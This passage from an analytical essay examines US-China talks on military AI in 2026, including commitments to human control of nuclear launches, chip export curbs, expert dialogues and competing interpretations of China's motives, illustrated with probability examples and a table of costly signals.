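China's account does not confirm either version. Xi said the two countries should guard against the security risks of AI and keep it "under human control", according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), a Xinhua report on Guangming Online. The report does not mention military decisions. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Xi had already used almost the same words at the White House in September, when the subject was AI in general.

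Bessent may still have described the conversation accurately. The idea fits what China has said since 2021, so Beijing would have had no obvious reason to reject it. But in Lima both governments published the same commitment, so each could hold the other to it. After Shenzhen, an American official accusing China of breaking the agreement could cite only Bessent's interview.

Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Trump said he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI. A private understanding between two leaders is compatible with opposing global rules, but it does not constrain the other countries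 that build autonomous weapons.

One of them, Russia, took part in a separate meeting that afternoon. Xi, Trump and Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. In *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, Croucher (2026) goes through the text clause by clause and notes that it sets no date, venue or agenda for the dialogue. None of the clauses Croucher quotes concerns AI, so the declaration did not extend the Lima commitment to Russia.

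The three leaders also did not announce negotiations to reduce nuclear weapons, which China has consistently refused to join. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains that China has less reason to accept limits because the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000 warheads, far more than China. China could be reluctant to limit military AI for the same reason, as long as it believes the United States is ahead.

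China's defence minister, Dong, did not take part in any of this. He was visiting Italy and Britain from 15 to 21 November, according to the Ministry of National Defense's *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录* (2026). Leaders can agree on a principle without their defence ministers, but turning it into rules for the PLA would require officers who know what the PLA's software does.

Xinhua reported that the two sides would draw up an action plan for what it called a "relationship of strategic stability". The phrase here covers relations in general, including trade, not only nuclear deterrence. The plan would be an obvious place for a written rule on military AI. Xi and Trump expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

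The United States meanwhile kept trying to slow China's progress. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said afterwards that the competition would not affect the agreement on human involvement. He also said that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

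### Unofficial talks

Chinese and American scholars and retired officials have discussed military AI for longer and in more detail than their governments have. Participants in the dialogue between Tsinghua and Brookings have worked on a glossary so that both sides mean the same things by the terms they use. If the two governments define "autonomous" differently, they can agree to ban autonomous weapons while each continues to build weapons that the other considers banned.

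Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, visited Tsinghua in the summer of 2026 and suggested a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define. Yang (2026), in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*, reports that Geiss thought a global convention was unrealistic for now and hoped that the United States and China would discuss the moratorium. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel, responded that the two countries should lead in writing the rules instead of waiting for Europe.

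Geiss also said that countries broadly agree on three principles: the laws of war apply to AI weapons, people must control the use of force, and AI should stay out of nuclear command and control. Agreement on the third seems doubtful. China has accepted human control over the decision to fire, but Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua considers a complete ban unrealistic, and many Chinese writers want AI in early warning.

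In July 2026, two months before the Washington summit, Tsinghua's Xiao Qian discussed strategic stability with Lu Chuanying and Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher, in the podcast *Strategic Stability in the Age of AI* (2026). In the podcast, from the Center for International Security and Strategy, they talked about informal government consultations on AI in Geneva and priorities for the official dialogue between China and the United States.

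Experts can discuss ideas that officials could not raise without seeming to make an offer. The incident channel and the principle of human control over nuclear weapons resemble experts' earlier proposals, though officials may have arrived at them independently. But nobody in these talks can commit the PLA to anything. Retired officers may know how serving officers think, but they do not know what the PLA's newest software can do, and could not reveal it if they did.

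### Slowing a rival or fearing the race

Some analysts think China warns mainly to slow a stronger rival. Kania suggested in 2018 that China's position on autonomous weapons might reflect the PLA's concept of "legal warfare", the use of international law to gain an advantage over an opponent. China's proposals fit this reading well, because they would forbid the use of weapons that hardly anyone has, allow their development, and ask the leading power not to seek an advantage that China is itself trying to gain. The defence ministry named the United States in its warning about algorithms that kill, but did not mention the autonomous strikes that PLA writers recommend.

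The other interpretation is that Chinese leaders fear the race but will not hold back alone. Chinese officials told Gregory Allen privately in 2018 that AI could cause accidental escalation, and specialists write the same in journals for their Chinese peers. In an assurance game, restraint is worthwhile only if the other side will probably join in. A government in that position would warn about the race, propose common rules and build weapons in the meantime, much as China does.

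The second reading explains more of the evidence, including the anxious journal articles and Chen's essay, but it doesn't easily explain China's secrecy. A government that wanted both sides to hold back would have good reason to show some restraint itself, yet China has published almost nothing about how the PLA controls its AI. Ding and Jiang might reply that secrecy protects the weaker side, which has more to lose if its rival finds out how far behind it is.

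China also suspects the United States of using safety proposals to gain an advantage. Sun told AFP that China worries "security" may become a tool to restrict its technological development, and the restrictions on chips give that worry a solid basis. Trump has said that the United States leads China in AI and that he wants to keep that lead. Even a sincere safety proposal will probably fail while each government suspects the other's motives.

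China's contradictory signals may also come from different institutions, each of which could be sincere about its own concerns. The diplomats who write position papers do not run the PLA's programmes, and the officers who run them do not need to believe the papers. Chen's ministry worries about hackers and the party's survival.

### Acts that would tell the readings apart

China would give similar speeches under either reading, so more speeches will not settle the dispute. An act is informative only if a government that feared the race would be much more likely to take it than one that just wanted to slow a rival.

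Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer thinks a government is equally likely to fear the race or to want only to slow its rival. A government that fears the race would have a 95 percent chance of promising to keep people in charge of nuclear launches. One that wants only to slow its rival would have an 80 percent chance, because the promise requires it to give up so little. After the promise, the observer should raise the probability that the government fears the race from 50 percent to only 95 ÷ (95 + 80), or about 54 percent.

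Suppose that the United States offers a limit that both sides can check and that would stop a Chinese programme. Suppose also that a government that fears the race has a 60 percent chance of accepting, and one that does not fear it has a 10 percent chance. If China accepts, the chance that it fears the race rises to about 86 percent (60 ÷ 70). If it refuses, the chance falls to about 31 percent (40 ÷ 130). A refusal is less conclusive than an acceptance because even a frightened government might reject inspections that would expose its weaknesses.

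Several acts would meet this standard better than anything China has done so far.

| Act | Why it would be costly for China |
|---|---|
| Widen the definition of banned weapons to cover drones that nobody can recall | It would rule out a remedy for jamming that PLA writers recommend |
| Accept checkable limits on swarms | China has the world's largest drone industry, so it might give up an advantage |
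| Publish the PLA's rules for approving autonomous weapons | Foreign governments could compare the rules with what the PLA buys |
| Report a Chinese military accident through the incident channel | The PLA would have to admit a fault and reveal something about a system |
| Continue crisis talks after a US arms sale to Taiwan | Beijing would lose a way of showing its anger |

A Chinese offer to limit drone swarms would be better evidence of sincerity than an offer to freeze the most powerful AI models. A country that is behind gains from almost any freeze, so China might offer to freeze those models whether it feared an arms race or only wanted to slow its rival. But China may be ahead in cheap drones, and a government that wanted only to slow its rival would not offer to limit them.

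The United States has never proposed a binding limit on autonomous weapons that would apply to both countries. It also voted against the UN resolution in 2025 and did not endorse the REAIM declaration in 2026. China can therefore keep supporting restraint in principle without having to accept or refuse a specific offer.

The last two acts in the table do not require an American proposal. The Trump administration will probably approve another arms sale to Taiwan, and Beijing will then have to decide whether the officers who met in Washington in November should keep meeting. A military accident involving AI is harder to predict. If a Chinese drone malfunctions near an American ship, the PLA will have to decide within hours whether to use the channel, and its commanders will know that an honest report could end their careers.
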